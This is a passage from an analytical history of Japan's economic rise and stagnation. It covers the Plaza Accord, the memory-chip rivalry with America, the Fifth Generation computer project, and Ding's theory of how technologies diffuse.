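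### From the strong yen to the lost decade

Japan's growth in the early 1980s depended on exports and investment. Michael Pettis, the Peking University professor who bet against The Economist's date for China, explained in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2010) that a cheap yen and low interest rates helped manufacturers, while household spending was a low and falling share of the economy. America ran a large trade deficit and wanted the yen to rise.

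On 22 September 1985 the finance ministers of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to weaken the dollar. It fell from about 240 yen shortly before the meeting to 127 yen by 1988. Japanese exports became more expensive abroad, and growth slowed for a time.

The government responded by making credit cheap and encouraging investment. Much of the borrowed money went into land and shares. Japanese banks usually lent against land, so when land prices rose, companies could borrow more against the land they already owned. They used the loans to buy more land, which pushed prices up again. Property and share prices rose as much as sixfold, according to The Economist's *Land of the setting sun* (2009). At the peak, Japanese companies made up more than half the value of the world's stock markets, as the analyst Peter Tasker recalls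 in a memoir of the period.

Some foreign admirers thought Japan was immune to a crash. The Dutch journalist Karel van Wolferen wrote in 1989 that Western theories about bursting bubbles didn't apply, because Japanese officials and companies worked together so closely that they could control the economy. Share prices began to fall within months, and land prices followed. By 1998 the stock market was 60% below its peak, and some property had lost 80% of its value. Alvin Rabushka summarises a speech in which Eiko Shinotsuka, of the Bank of Japan's policy board, gave the example of luxury hotels on remote islands that were built at the top of the market and were worth little afterwards.

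The fall in land prices also left loans larger than the value of the land behind them, and many borrowers could not repay. The banks were insolvent by ordinary accounting standards, but Chatham House's *Japan and the Economic Crisis* (2008) describes how they and the government avoided admitting it for nearly a decade. Loose accounting rules helped them. A semi-official estimate in the mid-1990s put the bad debts at 50 trillion yen, but The National Interest's *Making Sense of Japan* said nobody believed it. Late in 1997 the finance ministry raised its estimate to 76.7 trillion yen, or 15% of GDP, and a senior official warned that the true total might be 30% higher.

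Officials had some reason to hope that growth would solve the problem. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the last quarter of 1995, and the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, saw signs of a recovery. But the economy shrank in 1997. The government had by then spent about 75 trillion yen on public works, but banks were still lending too little for companies to expand. Industrial output took 15 years to pass its 1991 peak.

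Japan's working-age population began to shrink in the mid-1990s, which made recovery harder. A shrinking workforce reduces growth in the equation that Bergson's argument about the Soviet Union led to. If labour falls by 0.5% a year and the weight of capital is 0.4, productivity has to rise by 0.3% a year to keep output level. Ageing helps explain why Japan never returned to the growth of the 1980s, but it can't explain the crash, which came several years before the decline began.

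### Did American pressure stop Japan?

Many people in China believe that America used the Plaza Accord to defeat a rival. Chinese policymakers see it as a ploy that pushed Japan into a depression, according to the South China Morning Post's *As US mulls new Plaza Accord, China should learn from Japan's fate*. The financial journalist Anthony Rowley similarly argues in *Japan then, China now* that the accord did what Washington wanted, making Japanese exports less competitive and forcing companies to move production abroad.

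Pettis rejects this in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Plaza Accord and Its Relevance for China* (2026). He points out that Japan and other countries had intervened for years to keep the dollar high, which hurt American manufacturers. An exchange rate involves two countries, so if Japan could influence it, America could too. He also cites the Maekawa Commission, which the Japanese prime minister had set up to study the trade surplus. In 1986 it reported that the surplus, at 3.6% of national product, had become a danger to Japan, and that the country needed a new growth model. To Pettis this meant giving households a larger share of income so that they could buy more of what Japan produced. A stronger yen would have helped by making imports cheaper, but Tokyo offset its effect with cheap credit and still more investment, which made the original problem worse.

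The timing supports Pettis's view. If the strong yen had crippled the economy, the damage should have appeared in the late 1980s, but Japan kept growing by 4 to 5% a year until the end of the decade. The long stagnation began only after the bubble burst. Exports did not collapse either, as the growing surpluses show. West Germany signed the same accord and its currency also rose sharply, but it had no comparable bubble.

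Rowley's argument still has some merit. Japan cut interest rates because the yen had risen, and the yen rose partly because the United States insisted on it. Pettis (2010) himself wrote that Japan "had no choice" about letting its currency rise, since a country with a trade surplus has little bargaining power in a trade war. American pressure therefore helped cause the policy that led to the bubble, though Japan could have chosen a different policy.

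Japan probably wouldn't have passed America without the accord. Pettis thinks Tokyo had put off the adjustment for so long that growth would have slowed sharply without easy credit. Japan would also still have had half of America's population. In one respect the accord brought the forecasts closer to coming true, because a stronger yen made Japan's economy larger in dollars.

### How close Japan came

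Japan's economy came closest in size to America's in 1995, when it was 71% as large at market exchange rates. The Dupuy Institute's *Where Did Japan Go?* (2018) gives the sizes of the two economies that year as $5.4 trillion and $7.7 trillion. Japan's economy was 25% as large as America's by 2017 and about 14% as large by 2024, when Japan's was about $4 trillion and America's about $29 trillion.

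| Year | At market exchange rates | Adjusted for local prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 21% | |
| 1973 | | 27% |
| 1991 | 60% | |
| 1992 | | 42% |
| 1995 | 71% | |
| 2008 | | 30% |
| 2017 | 25% | |
| 2024 | about 14% | a little over 20% |

The right-hand column shows how much of the peak came from the exchange rate. Japan's real output was 42% of America's in 1992, on Krugman's figures, and it grew more slowly than America's over the next three years. So at least 29 points of the 71% peak, or two-fifths of it, came from the high yen, which made Japanese goods and services look more expensive than American ones. The weak yen of the 2020s makes Japan's economy look smaller than it is.

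Japan overtook America in income per person even more suddenly. In 1985, income per person was $11,330 in Japan and $16,400 in America, according to the World Bank. By 1987 Japan was $1,239 ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Per-Capita Wealth Beats America's by $1,239*. At the growth rates of the time, Japanese output could have risen by only about 10% in those two years, so nearly all the rest of Japan's gain came from the yen's rise against the dollar.

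The same arithmetic explains the forecasts of 1995. The dollar averaged about 94 yen that year but fell to nearly 80 in the spring. At 80 yen the Japanese economy would have been about 84% as large as America's, and at 67 yen the two would have been equal. Fingleton expected the dollar to fall to 65 yen before the end of the decade, which on the 1995 figures would have put Japan ahead with no increase in output. The dollar recovered instead, and *Fingleton's 1995 rebuttal of the "basket case Japan" story*, a later defence on his website, calls the exchange rate the book's only significant error. That is too generous, because by 2000 American GDP had passed $10 trillion, while Japan's had hardly grown in yen and would have been only about $8 trillion even at 65 yen to the dollar.

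One extrapolation about Japan did come true. Central Banking's *US warns Japan over 'boxcar' economy* reported a conference speech by Paul O'Neill, who became US Treasury secretary in 2001. He said that on current trends Japan's economy would fall behind China's and end up a quarter the size of America's. He gave no date, which makes the forecast easier to meet, but China passed Japan in 2010, and Japan's economy reached a quarter of the size of America's in 2017.

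### What Japan kept

Japan remained rich. Its output per person in 2008 was 72% of America's at PPP, according to estimates cited in the Cambridge Gazette, and its people lived about four years longer. Fingleton points out that during the 1990s another 2.2 million households acquired a car and foreign holidays rose by 60%. He thinks the growth figures missed much of this improvement because prices were falling. Official GDP is meant to adjust for falling prices, so this can explain only part of the gap between the statistics and what he saw. He also claims that Japanese leaders exaggerated the country's troubles to calm Washington, which is much harder to believe given how many banks and companies failed.

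He is more convincing about manufacturing. In 2005 he listed products that other countries' factories could hardly do without, including precision machine tools, carbon fibre, camera lenses and the tiny motors in disk drives. Japan had 57% of the world's industrial robots, according to CIA figures he quotes, and Nikon and Canon made more than two-thirds of the machines that print circuits on chips. General Motors had outproduced Toyota by more than two to one in the late 1980s, but Toyota was about to become the world's largest carmaker. It later became the best-selling carmaker in America, which caused little of the alarm that Japanese cars had caused in the 1980s.

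Fingleton sometimes overstates his case. He calls the silicon for chips a Japanese monopoly, for example, although German, South Korean and Taiwanese companies also make it. Some of the leads he listed were temporary, and the Dutch company ASML has since taken the lead in the most advanced chip-printing machines. But Japan won and kept a lead in production in several industries while its economy fell further behind America's in total size.

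A few observers described the contest in these terms at the time. In 1985 the head of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, told the New York Times that Japan was ahead in productivity in cars, steel and robotics, and America in fundamental research. *What the 1980s 'Japan Panic' Tells Us About Today's 'China Threat'* (2026), in The Diplomat, quotes the remark as an example of the period's alarm. The remark was alarmed in tone, but it was more accurate than most of the forecasts because it distinguished the kind of leadership Japan had from the kind it lacked.

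## Japan's lead in memory chips, 1976 to 2000

In the 1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. The most important kind was dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which holds the data a computer is using. Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% to 20%, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996). Many Americans expected Japan to take the lead in other chips and then in computers. Japan did not, and in the 1990s it lost its lead in DRAM to South Korea.

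### Five rivals in one laboratory

In the mid-1970s Japanese chipmakers trailed the Americans and relied on American machinery. Japan's state telephone company started a project to develop denser chips in 1975, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. In 1976 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five computer makers, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, into a four-year research programme on very-large-scale integration, or fitting very many transistors onto one chip. The aim was to match IBM's next generation of large computers. METI, the ministry's successor, puts the cost at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion.

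About 100 researchers from the competing companies worked together in rented space at NEC. Their director, Yasuo Tarui, recalls in the museum's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* that they kept to problems every company shared, such as printing finer circuits and growing better silicon crystals. Each company designed its own products. Sigurdson (2004) notes in *VLSI Revisited* that the organisers gave the laboratory a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would not benefit from having it next door.

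Most accounts treat the programme as a great success, and Sigurdson thinks all five companies came out of it with better manufacturing methods. It is harder to say how much difference the programme made. The planners expected companies to need electron beams to draw circuits soon, but engineers kept improving the older optical method, so companies didn't need electron beams in the 1980s. Some company insiders argue that only the equipment makers benefited. According to a 2007 review cited in the Mercatus Center's *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse*, attempts to model Japanese industrial policy as a whole found little or no effect on growth.

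The subsidies were also small. METI estimates that they never exceeded 0.5% of the participating companies' sales, compared with 1.3 to 4.1% for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017. But the Japanese companies sold much besides chips, and Sigurdson estimates that the programme's money equalled 3 or 4% of Japanese chip sales in its early years. That was probably enough to help five companies catch up at the same time, but it doesn't explain how they got so far ahead.

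### Yields and investment

One company's DRAM chip can replace another's, so buyers choose by price and reliability. The price a company can afford to charge depends heavily on its yield, which is the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that work:

cost of a working chip = cost of the wafer / (chips on the wafer × yield)

Japanese factories had higher yields (the share of chips that work), mainly because of careful quality control. Higher yields lower the cost of each working chip. If a wafer costs $400 to process and holds 200 chips, each working chip costs $4 when half of them work and $2.50 when 80% do. As chips grew larger and defects more common, Japanese engineers also added a way to repair faulty chips, according to the museum's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances*.

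A new generation of DRAM chips arrived about every three years, each holding four times as much data as the last. The 16K chip, which stored about 16,000 bits, appeared in 1976, the 64K chip in 1979, the 256K chip in 1982 and the one-megabit chip in 1985. Each generation needed new machinery, and a production line for one-megabit chips cost more than $100 million. Once the line was built, each extra chip cost little to make, so companies were tempted to cut prices in a recession to keep their factories busy. A company that was late with the next generation could lose most of its sales within months.

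Japanese companies spent more than American ones on every generation of chips. The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, estimated that from 1970 to 1985 Japanese companies spent about 35% of their chip revenue on factories and equipment and 13% on research, while American companies that made chips for sale spent about 20% and 10%.

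Japanese chipmakers could afford this because they were divisions of large electronics companies, often with a bank in the same business group. Profits from other products paid for chip factories in bad years. American chipmakers were mostly smaller specialists, and their average shareholder kept the stock for less than nine months, so managers had little reason to make investments that would take five years to pay off. But American companies were not always short of money. In the profitable years of 1983 and 1984, many of them used their cash to repay long-term debt.

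Sales at home also helped Japan. A company learns to make chips more cheaply as it makes more of them, so protecting its home market can lower the cost of the chips it exports. *Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) simulated the competition in 16K chips and found that protection had given Japanese companies a crucial advantage. But the protection was far from complete. Until the mid-1980s, American companies had a larger share of Japan's chip market than Japanese companies had of America's.

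### When Japan passed America

Japan took the lead in DRAM in 1981, according to Bartl, in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, and won about two-thirds of the market for 64K chips and more than 80% for 256K chips. It took longer to pass America in chips of all kinds. The market researcher Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989) gives sales for each year, from which these shares follow:

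| Year | Japan's share of all chips | America's share | Yen per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 35% | 51% | 221 |
| 1982 | 35% | 51% | 248 |
| 1983 | 39% | 49% | 235 |
| 1984 | 40% | 48% | 237 |
| 1985 | 42% | 45% | 238 |
| 1986 | 46% | 42% | 167 |
| 1987 | 48% | 39% | 144 |
| 1988 | 51% | 37% | 130 |

Sigurdson puts the peak a year later, with Japan at 53% and America at 37%. Hutcheson, in *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*, puts Japan's peak at only 46%, in 1988.

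The strong yen made Japan's chip sales pass America's sooner, just as it made Japan's whole economy look larger. Japanese chip sales rose by 40% in dollars in 1986 but fell by about 2% in yen. At the 1985 exchange rate, Japan would still have been well behind America that year. This calculation overstates the yen's effect, because Japanese companies sold many of their chips abroad at world prices, and a stronger yen doesn't raise the dollar value of those sales. The yen doesn't explain Japan's lead in DRAM, which was already large before the yen rose.

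The date also depends on whose chips are counted. Dataquest left out companies that made chips only for their own use, including IBM, then the world's largest chipmaker. With those companies included, America still led Japan by 50% to 39% in 1986, according to the Defense Science Board.

### The Pentagon's warning

In December 1985 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board whether the armed forces might come to depend on foreign chips. A task force led by Norman Augustine heard from about 50 witnesses and reported in February 1987. It reasoned that America relied on better weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. Better weapons required better electronics, which required the best chips, and only companies that made chips in very large numbers could stay ahead in chip technology. Since Japan was winning that business, the task force predicted that "within the next decade" American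 forces would depend on foreign technology for critical capabilities.

Dependence on foreign chips was low at the time. A survey of ten Air Force space systems found that only about 3% of the types of chip in them were foreign. The trend worried the task force more. It pointed out that all the memory in Cray supercomputers, which American intelligence agencies used, was already Japanese. It also noted that in 1985 Japanese researchers had more papers than Americans at the leading conference on chip circuits for the first time. ASPI's count of Chinese papers is similar evidence, though it covers many more fields. Japan's case shows that a lead in papers doesn't always become a lasting lead in the industry.

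Others repeated the warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our Endangered Industrial Base* complained that the report had received too little attention. In *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, McCarten accepted the danger but thought the Pentagon was the wrong institution to rescue the industry.

The prediction had a date but no threshold for dependence, so it is hard to score. The task force thought DRAM set the pace for all chips, and that the manufacture of microprocessors and other types was "very likely to follow DRAMs" abroad. It acknowledged that America was still ahead in design but expected that lead to shrink. But American companies still dominated microprocessors ten years later. America eventually came to rely on a foreign manufacturer for its most advanced chips, but that manufacturer was TSMC in Taiwan, and the reliance came much later than the task force expected.

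### Price floors, tariffs and Sematech

American chipmakers had lobbied together since 1977, when five of them founded the Semiconductor Industry Association. During the 1985 recession, the association complained that Japan was keeping foreign chips out. Several companies also accused Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. Bown writes in *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war* that the industry wanted this fight but was drawn into the later trade war with China against its will.

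The two governments settled the complaints in the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986. Japan agreed to stop dumping in America and other markets. To enforce this, the US Commerce Department used Japanese companies' costs to calculate minimum prices, while MITI monitored exports and tried to limit production. Japan also agreed to help foreign companies win 20% of its chip market within five years. In March 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was breaking the agreement and announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, the first such retaliation against Japan since the war.

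When demand for computers recovered in 1988, DRAM prices in America soared. Computer makers formed their own lobby the next year, and in 1991 they got the anti-dumping rules removed from the renewed agreement. The foreign share of Japan's chip market had reached only about 15% by then, but it rose to 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. The market-share target covered all foreign companies, so Korean sales counted too.

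The task force's main proposal was a research consortium, which American companies founded in August 1987 as Sematech. It copied the Japanese idea of competitors working together on manufacturing. Its budget was about $200 million a year, half from the Pentagon and half from the members. The government released its first $100 million in May 1988, when Sematech had 14 member companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech* (1988).

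Sematech first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in its own laboratories, mostly on building and running an experimental factory in Texas. It changed the plan in 1989, when an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. By 1991 nearly half the budget went to outside research, mainly at equipment companies. Sematech's original goal was for America to regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, predicted that America would only match Japan in equipment by then, and that Japan would still have lower costs because of its higher yields. Only half of Sematech's members said they were breaking even or seeing a return on their investment, according to Tech Monitor.

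### Intel, Samsung and the end of Japan's lead

Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985 and concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Programs written for one microprocessor design generally don't run on another, so customers couldn't switch to a cheaper supplier as easily as they could with memory. As personal computers spread, Intel's chip sales rose from $991 million in 1986 to $2.35 billion in 1988.

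Other American companies designed chips and paid someone else to make them. Chips and Technologies, one of the earliest, increased its sales from $41 million to $160 million over the same two years. Such companies could change their products quickly and didn't have to spend $100 million on a factory every three years.

Japanese companies were badly placed to follow. In 1984 consumer electronics made up 47% of chip demand in Japan but only 8% in America, where computers and other data processing made up 44%. Sigurdson adds that success with DRAM made Japanese managers overconfident, and that they failed to see how different the newer chips were. The Pentagon's advisers made a similar mistake in assuming that whoever led in memory would lead in everything else.

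Korean companies then challenged Japan in DRAM itself. Its simple, standard design had helped Japanese companies enter the market, and it did the same for Korean companies willing to invest heavily. Samsung's chip sales grew from $95 million in 1985 to $905 million in 1988. Japan's chipmakers had depended on profits from their parent companies' other businesses, and those profits shrank in the recession of the early 1990s. Samsung moved ahead in the 64-megabit generation, while Micron, a small American company, cut its costs by shrinking its chips so that more fitted on a wafer.

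By 1994 Japan's share of all chips had fallen about ten percentage points from its peak, according to Hutcheson's figures. Fujitsu left the DRAM market in 1998, and a year later Hitachi and NEC merged their DRAM businesses into the company that became Elpida. In 2002 Samsung was the largest producer and Micron the second, according to The Globalist's *Memory Loss* (2002). Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it in 2013.

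### How much American policy contributed

By 2003, Japanese experts commonly believed that Sematech had played a large part in America's recovery, according to a research note on the Pentagon report (Tani 2003). GAO, the American government's auditor, however, found in *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* that American companies had stopped losing market share but that it was unclear how much credit Sematech deserved.

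The timing makes it unlikely that Sematech started the recovery. Intel's sales had more than doubled by the end of 1988, the year Sematech received its first federal money. America's overall share stopped falling at about the same time, before Sematech had turned to helping equipment suppliers and well before it expected to match Japanese equipment. Sematech's budget was only about 1% of American chip sales. It may have helped American companies gain ground later in the 1990s, especially by keeping domestic equipment makers in business.

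The 1986 agreement had a clearer effect on prices, though it came too late to keep Intel in DRAM. Micron, which had brought one of the dumping complaints, was among the few American companies still selling DRAM. Its sales rose from $63 million in 1986 to $331 million in 1988, and in 1989 it made $106 million in profit. It might not have survived without the higher prices. But the price floors also raised costs for American computer makers. And because the floors applied only to Japanese companies, Samsung was free to expand. Its sales nearly tripled in 1988, the year of the shortage. Some large buyers also turned to Korean and Taiwanese suppliers to avoid depending on Japan.

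American policy therefore probably did more to weaken Japan in memory chips than to restore America's lead in them. The largest American gains came from microprocessors and new chip designs, where the policy played a smaller part. The price rules may have helped Intel because they covered another type of memory it made, and the 20% target helped all foreign companies sell in Japan. But neither seems likely to explain much of Intel's growth.

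### Japan's hold on materials and equipment

Japan did better in the industries that supply chipmakers. Before the 1980s an American company, GCA, made about 90% of the machines that print circuits on wafers. Nikon introduced a competing machine in 1980 and Canon in 1983, and by the middle of the decade the two almost dominated the market. ASML later overtook them, but other Japanese suppliers lasted longer than the chipmakers they had grown alongside. In 2004 Sigurdson found that Japanese companies were still very strong in silicon wafers, many other materials and testing equipment.

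Japanese companies are still strong in chipmaking materials and equipment. Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco are the world's largest makers of silicon wafers, and Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. Tokyo Electron makes the machines that apply it, and Advantest is a leading maker of chip testers. Japan is also strong in a few kinds of chips. Sony has about half the market for smartphone image sensors, and Renesas leads in the small processors that control cars, according to Japan Corporate History & Strategy's *Semiconductors*.

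These supply industries are much smaller than the one Japan lost. In 2003 the world spent about $21 billion on chipmaking equipment and $14 billion on materials, against $150 billion on chips. But the suppliers are hard to replace, because a chipmaker that changes a material or a machine may have to adjust its whole process to restore its yield. The Pentagon's advisers had worried about this too, because in 1987 one Japanese company already made nearly all the ceramic packages that protected military chips.

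## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American lead in computing

While Japanese companies were taking over the market for memory chips, their government also tried to lead the world in artificial intelligence. In April 1982 MITI, the ministry behind the joint chip laboratory, set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. The earlier generations, built in turn from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips, were used mainly for calculation and record-keeping. The new machines were meant to reason from stored knowledge.

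### What ICOT set out to build

An ordinary program lists the steps a computer should carry out. ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose it has the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. It can then infer that Ann is Carol's grandparent, although nobody has written the steps for finding a grandparent. Each use of a rule is an inference. A hard problem may take millions of inferences, many of which don't depend on each other, so ICOT planned to divide them among a large number of parallel processors.

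The planners announced their targets at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. They wanted about 1,000 processors making between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, when a large computer of the time could make perhaps 100,000. They also hoped for programs that would understand speech and pictures and translate between Japanese and English with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

The budget was modest for such aims. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen and the staff at about 100 young engineers. The usual figure of more than $400 million assumes 130 yen to the dollar, but at the 1982 rate the sum was worth about $218 million. By the mid-1980s, IBM was spending several billion dollars a year on research and development.

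ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* divides the work into three stages. The engineers first built machines with a single processor, then parallel ones, and finally the software and applications. They planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one. That is a sensible way to run research, but it also let them drop targets that had proved too hard.

### The warning and the replies to it

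Many Americans learned about the project from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They wrote that Japan would produce the next generation of computers, and that "those machines are going to be intelligent." They expected knowledge to become the main source of national wealth and warned that America could lose its lead in computing. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and had helped found companies that sold them. He knew the subject well, but he also had professional and financial reasons to believe that this kind of AI would succeed.

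America and Britain started programmes of their own. American computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a joint research company based in Texas. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised a vehicle that could drive itself, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage battles. Britain's Alvey Programme, which began the same year, had £350 million for joint research by companies and universities.

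None of these programmes produced the intelligent machines their founders hoped for. DARPA's vehicle could follow a road, but only slowly and in good conditions, and the agency gave up on it before the end of the decade. Japanese planning can't be the whole reason for ICOT's disappointing results, because the Americans and the British organised similar research differently and also fell short.

The fear of Japanese computers lasted for years. Frey (2020), in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*, recalls a 1988 meeting at which American experts assessed the new generation of Japanese machines. The New York Times reported that "any illusions that America had maintained its wide lead evaporated."

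### What ICOT delivered

The project ran a year longer than planned and ended in March 1993. ICOT declared that it had achieved its initial goal and built the world's fastest and largest computer system for processing knowledge.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 parallel processors | About 1,000 across several machines, the largest with 512 |
| 100 million to a billion inferences a second | The lower end of the range, on simple test programs |
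| A logic language and an operating system for parallel machines | KL1 and PIMOS, which both worked |
| Large knowledge bases | Two database systems, tested on biological data |
| Programs that reason | A theorem prover, and prototypes for legal reasoning and for writing programs |
| Translation, speech and pictures | Nothing close to the hopes of 1981 |

ICOT therefore met most of its engineering targets but missed the ones that would have mattered to the public. Outside experts praised the engineering. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) commended the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and the "enormous gains" from parallelism.

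The theorem prover shows how large those gains were. It ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. That is hard to achieve, because any part of a program that the processors can't share holds up the rest:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Here n is the number of processors and s is the share of the work that can't be divided. If s were 1%, 256 processors would run the program only 72 times faster. A speed-up of 220 means s was below 0.1%. But ICOT compared its machine with just one of the machine's processors, so the figure doesn't show whether the machine was faster than a computer a customer could buy.

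### Why ordinary computers overtook it

ICOT designed special processors for running logic programs. The makers of ordinary microprocessors sold them by the million and could pay for a new design every few years, and from the mid-1980s their chips became about 50% faster each year. At that rate a special design soon loses its advantage:

years until ordinary processors catch up = ln(initial advantage) / ln(1 + yearly improvement)

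If designers set out to build a machine ten times faster than anything on sale, other computers will catch up in less than six years, and building the machine may take three or four of those years. American companies had the same experience with Lisp machines, computers designed for the main programming language of American AI research. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became fast enough to replace them. ICOT spent the two years after the project moving KL1 and its main programs to ordinary computers running Unix.

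The parallel machines also made logic programming harder. When a program in Prolog, the best-known logic language, reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another line of reasoning. This is difficult to organise when hundreds of processors have to undo their work together. KL1 avoids the problem by choosing one line and never going back. Its programs ran well in parallel, but ICOT's researchers had to write the search for alternatives into them.

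A larger difficulty was that people had to supply the rules. Human language has so many exceptions that nobody could write enough rules to translate it well, and expert systems often failed on cases their builders hadn't thought of. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began to get better results in speech and translation by having computers learn statistical patterns from large collections of examples. Modern AI comes from this approach. ICOT was right that AI would need large parallel machines. But its overview contrasted its work with computers "oriented to numerical computation", whereas modern AI runs on parallel processors that do little except arithmetic.

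The Mercatus Center is harsher, calling the project a bad bet on software that MITI gave away because nobody wanted it. Demand was weak, but giving software away isn't itself evidence of failure. American universities also gave away versions of Unix and the programs that ran the early internet, and that software spread around the world on computers people already had.

### Personal computers and the internet

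Japan did well in computer hardware in these years. America's computer trade with Japan went from a surplus in 1980 to a $6 billion deficit in 1988, and in 1990 Japan's share of world computer production passed America's, according to figures cited by Ding. That year the US Commerce Department expected Japan to lead in most of twelve emerging technologies before 2000. But the computer business was already changing in ways that favoured America.

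IBM was in a hurry when it designed its first personal computer, launched in 1981, so it bought the microprocessor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. It let Microsoft sell the operating system to other companies, which allowed rivals to build computers that ran the same programs. Their competition lowered prices, and software developers could sell the same program to owners of any of these computers. IBM lost control of the market it had created, but American offices gained cheap computers and a wide choice of software.

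Japanese buyers had less choice. Early personal computers needed special hardware to display Japanese characters, so each maker developed its own design. NEC sold more than half of the machines, and software companies had to rewrite their programs for the others. In 1990 IBM's Japanese subsidiary released an operating system that could display Japanese on a standard computer, and in 1992 the American company Compaq brought cheap standard machines to Japan. Both came about ten years after IBM's original personal computer. Large Japanese companies also preferred custom software, which left a small market for packaged programs.

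The internet grew out of a network that DARPA started in 1969. The National Science Foundation connected American universities to a larger network in the 1980s, and private companies took over the main lines in 1995. Most American households paid a flat monthly charge for local calls, so they could stay connected for hours, while Japan's telephone company charged by the minute. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a European physics laboratory in Switzerland, but American companies such as Netscape and Amazon did the most to turn it into a business.

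New companies of this kind needed investors willing to lose money on most of them. The Mercatus Center cites a 2007 study by the economist Marcus Noland, which found that government finance in Japan had crowded out private finance and the skills that go with it. The center considers this one reason American venture capitalists had such a lead in funding computer and internet companies.

The American government had also spent heavily on computing, especially through the military. The army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, and from the 1960s DARPA helped build up university computer science. But Ding points out that civilian demand soon became much larger. In 1955, demand for Bell's transistors from two telephone networks alone was nearly ten times the demand from all military projects. Military funding probably sped up the development of computers by some years,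 but it can't explain why American shops and banks made better use of them in the 1990s.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding's theory is meant to explain that difference in use. According to the older leading-sector account, a country that dominates a new industry earns monopoly profits, which spread to the rest of its economy. If that account were right, Japan should have taken the lead. From 1960 to 1990 its leading industries grew faster than America's, and in 1990 the political scientist William Thompson named it America's main rival for "systemic leadership" on that basis.

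Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, but that they take decades to arrive because companies have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive. An electric motor, for example, did little to make a factory more productive until its owner rearranged the machines.

How widely a technology spreads depends mainly on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools and colleges that train large numbers of competent engineers. A few brilliant inventors may be enough to create a technology, but every company that adopts it needs someone who can fit it to local conditions. Ding tests this explanation against the leading-sector account in three industrial revolutions.

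| Period | Leading sectors | What spread widely | The skills it needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 18th and early 19th century | British cotton | Iron machinery | Mechanics | Britain took the lead |
| About 1870 to 1914 | German chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | Mechanical engineers | America took the lead |
| About 1960 to 2000 | Japanese chips and consumer electronics | Computers | Software engineers | America kept the lead |

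The accounts differ most in the timing they imply. British cotton grew quickly, but Ding argues that growth in Britain as a whole sped up later, as iron machinery reached other industries. Computers took just as long to speed up growth. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity began to grow rapidly only after 1995.

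Japan's productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, rose from half of the American level in 1955 to about 95% in 1991. It then hardly grew for a decade and was down to 83% of the American level by 2009. Japanese companies that made computers and electronics improved about as fast as American ones. The difference was in industries that used them, especially services:

| Measure | Japan | United States |
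|---|---|---|
| Services that used computers heavily: contribution to yearly growth in labour productivity, 1990–95 | Just over 0.6 points | Just over 0.2 points |
| The same, 1996–2000 | Under 0.2 points | Over 1.2 points |
| Software engineers with a graduate degree, 2007 | 10% | 20% |
| New computing specialists in 1995 (Japan = 1) | 1 | 1.7 |
| New computing specialists in 2001 (Japan = 1) | 1 | Nearly 3 |

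Ding also reports that the gap in computer use between America and Japan widened in the 1990s, and that South Korea overtook Japan. Japan began to get similar gains from computers only after 2000, at least five years behind America. European countries also kept up with America in making the technology but not in using it. The European experience is good evidence for Ding's distinction because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Japan.

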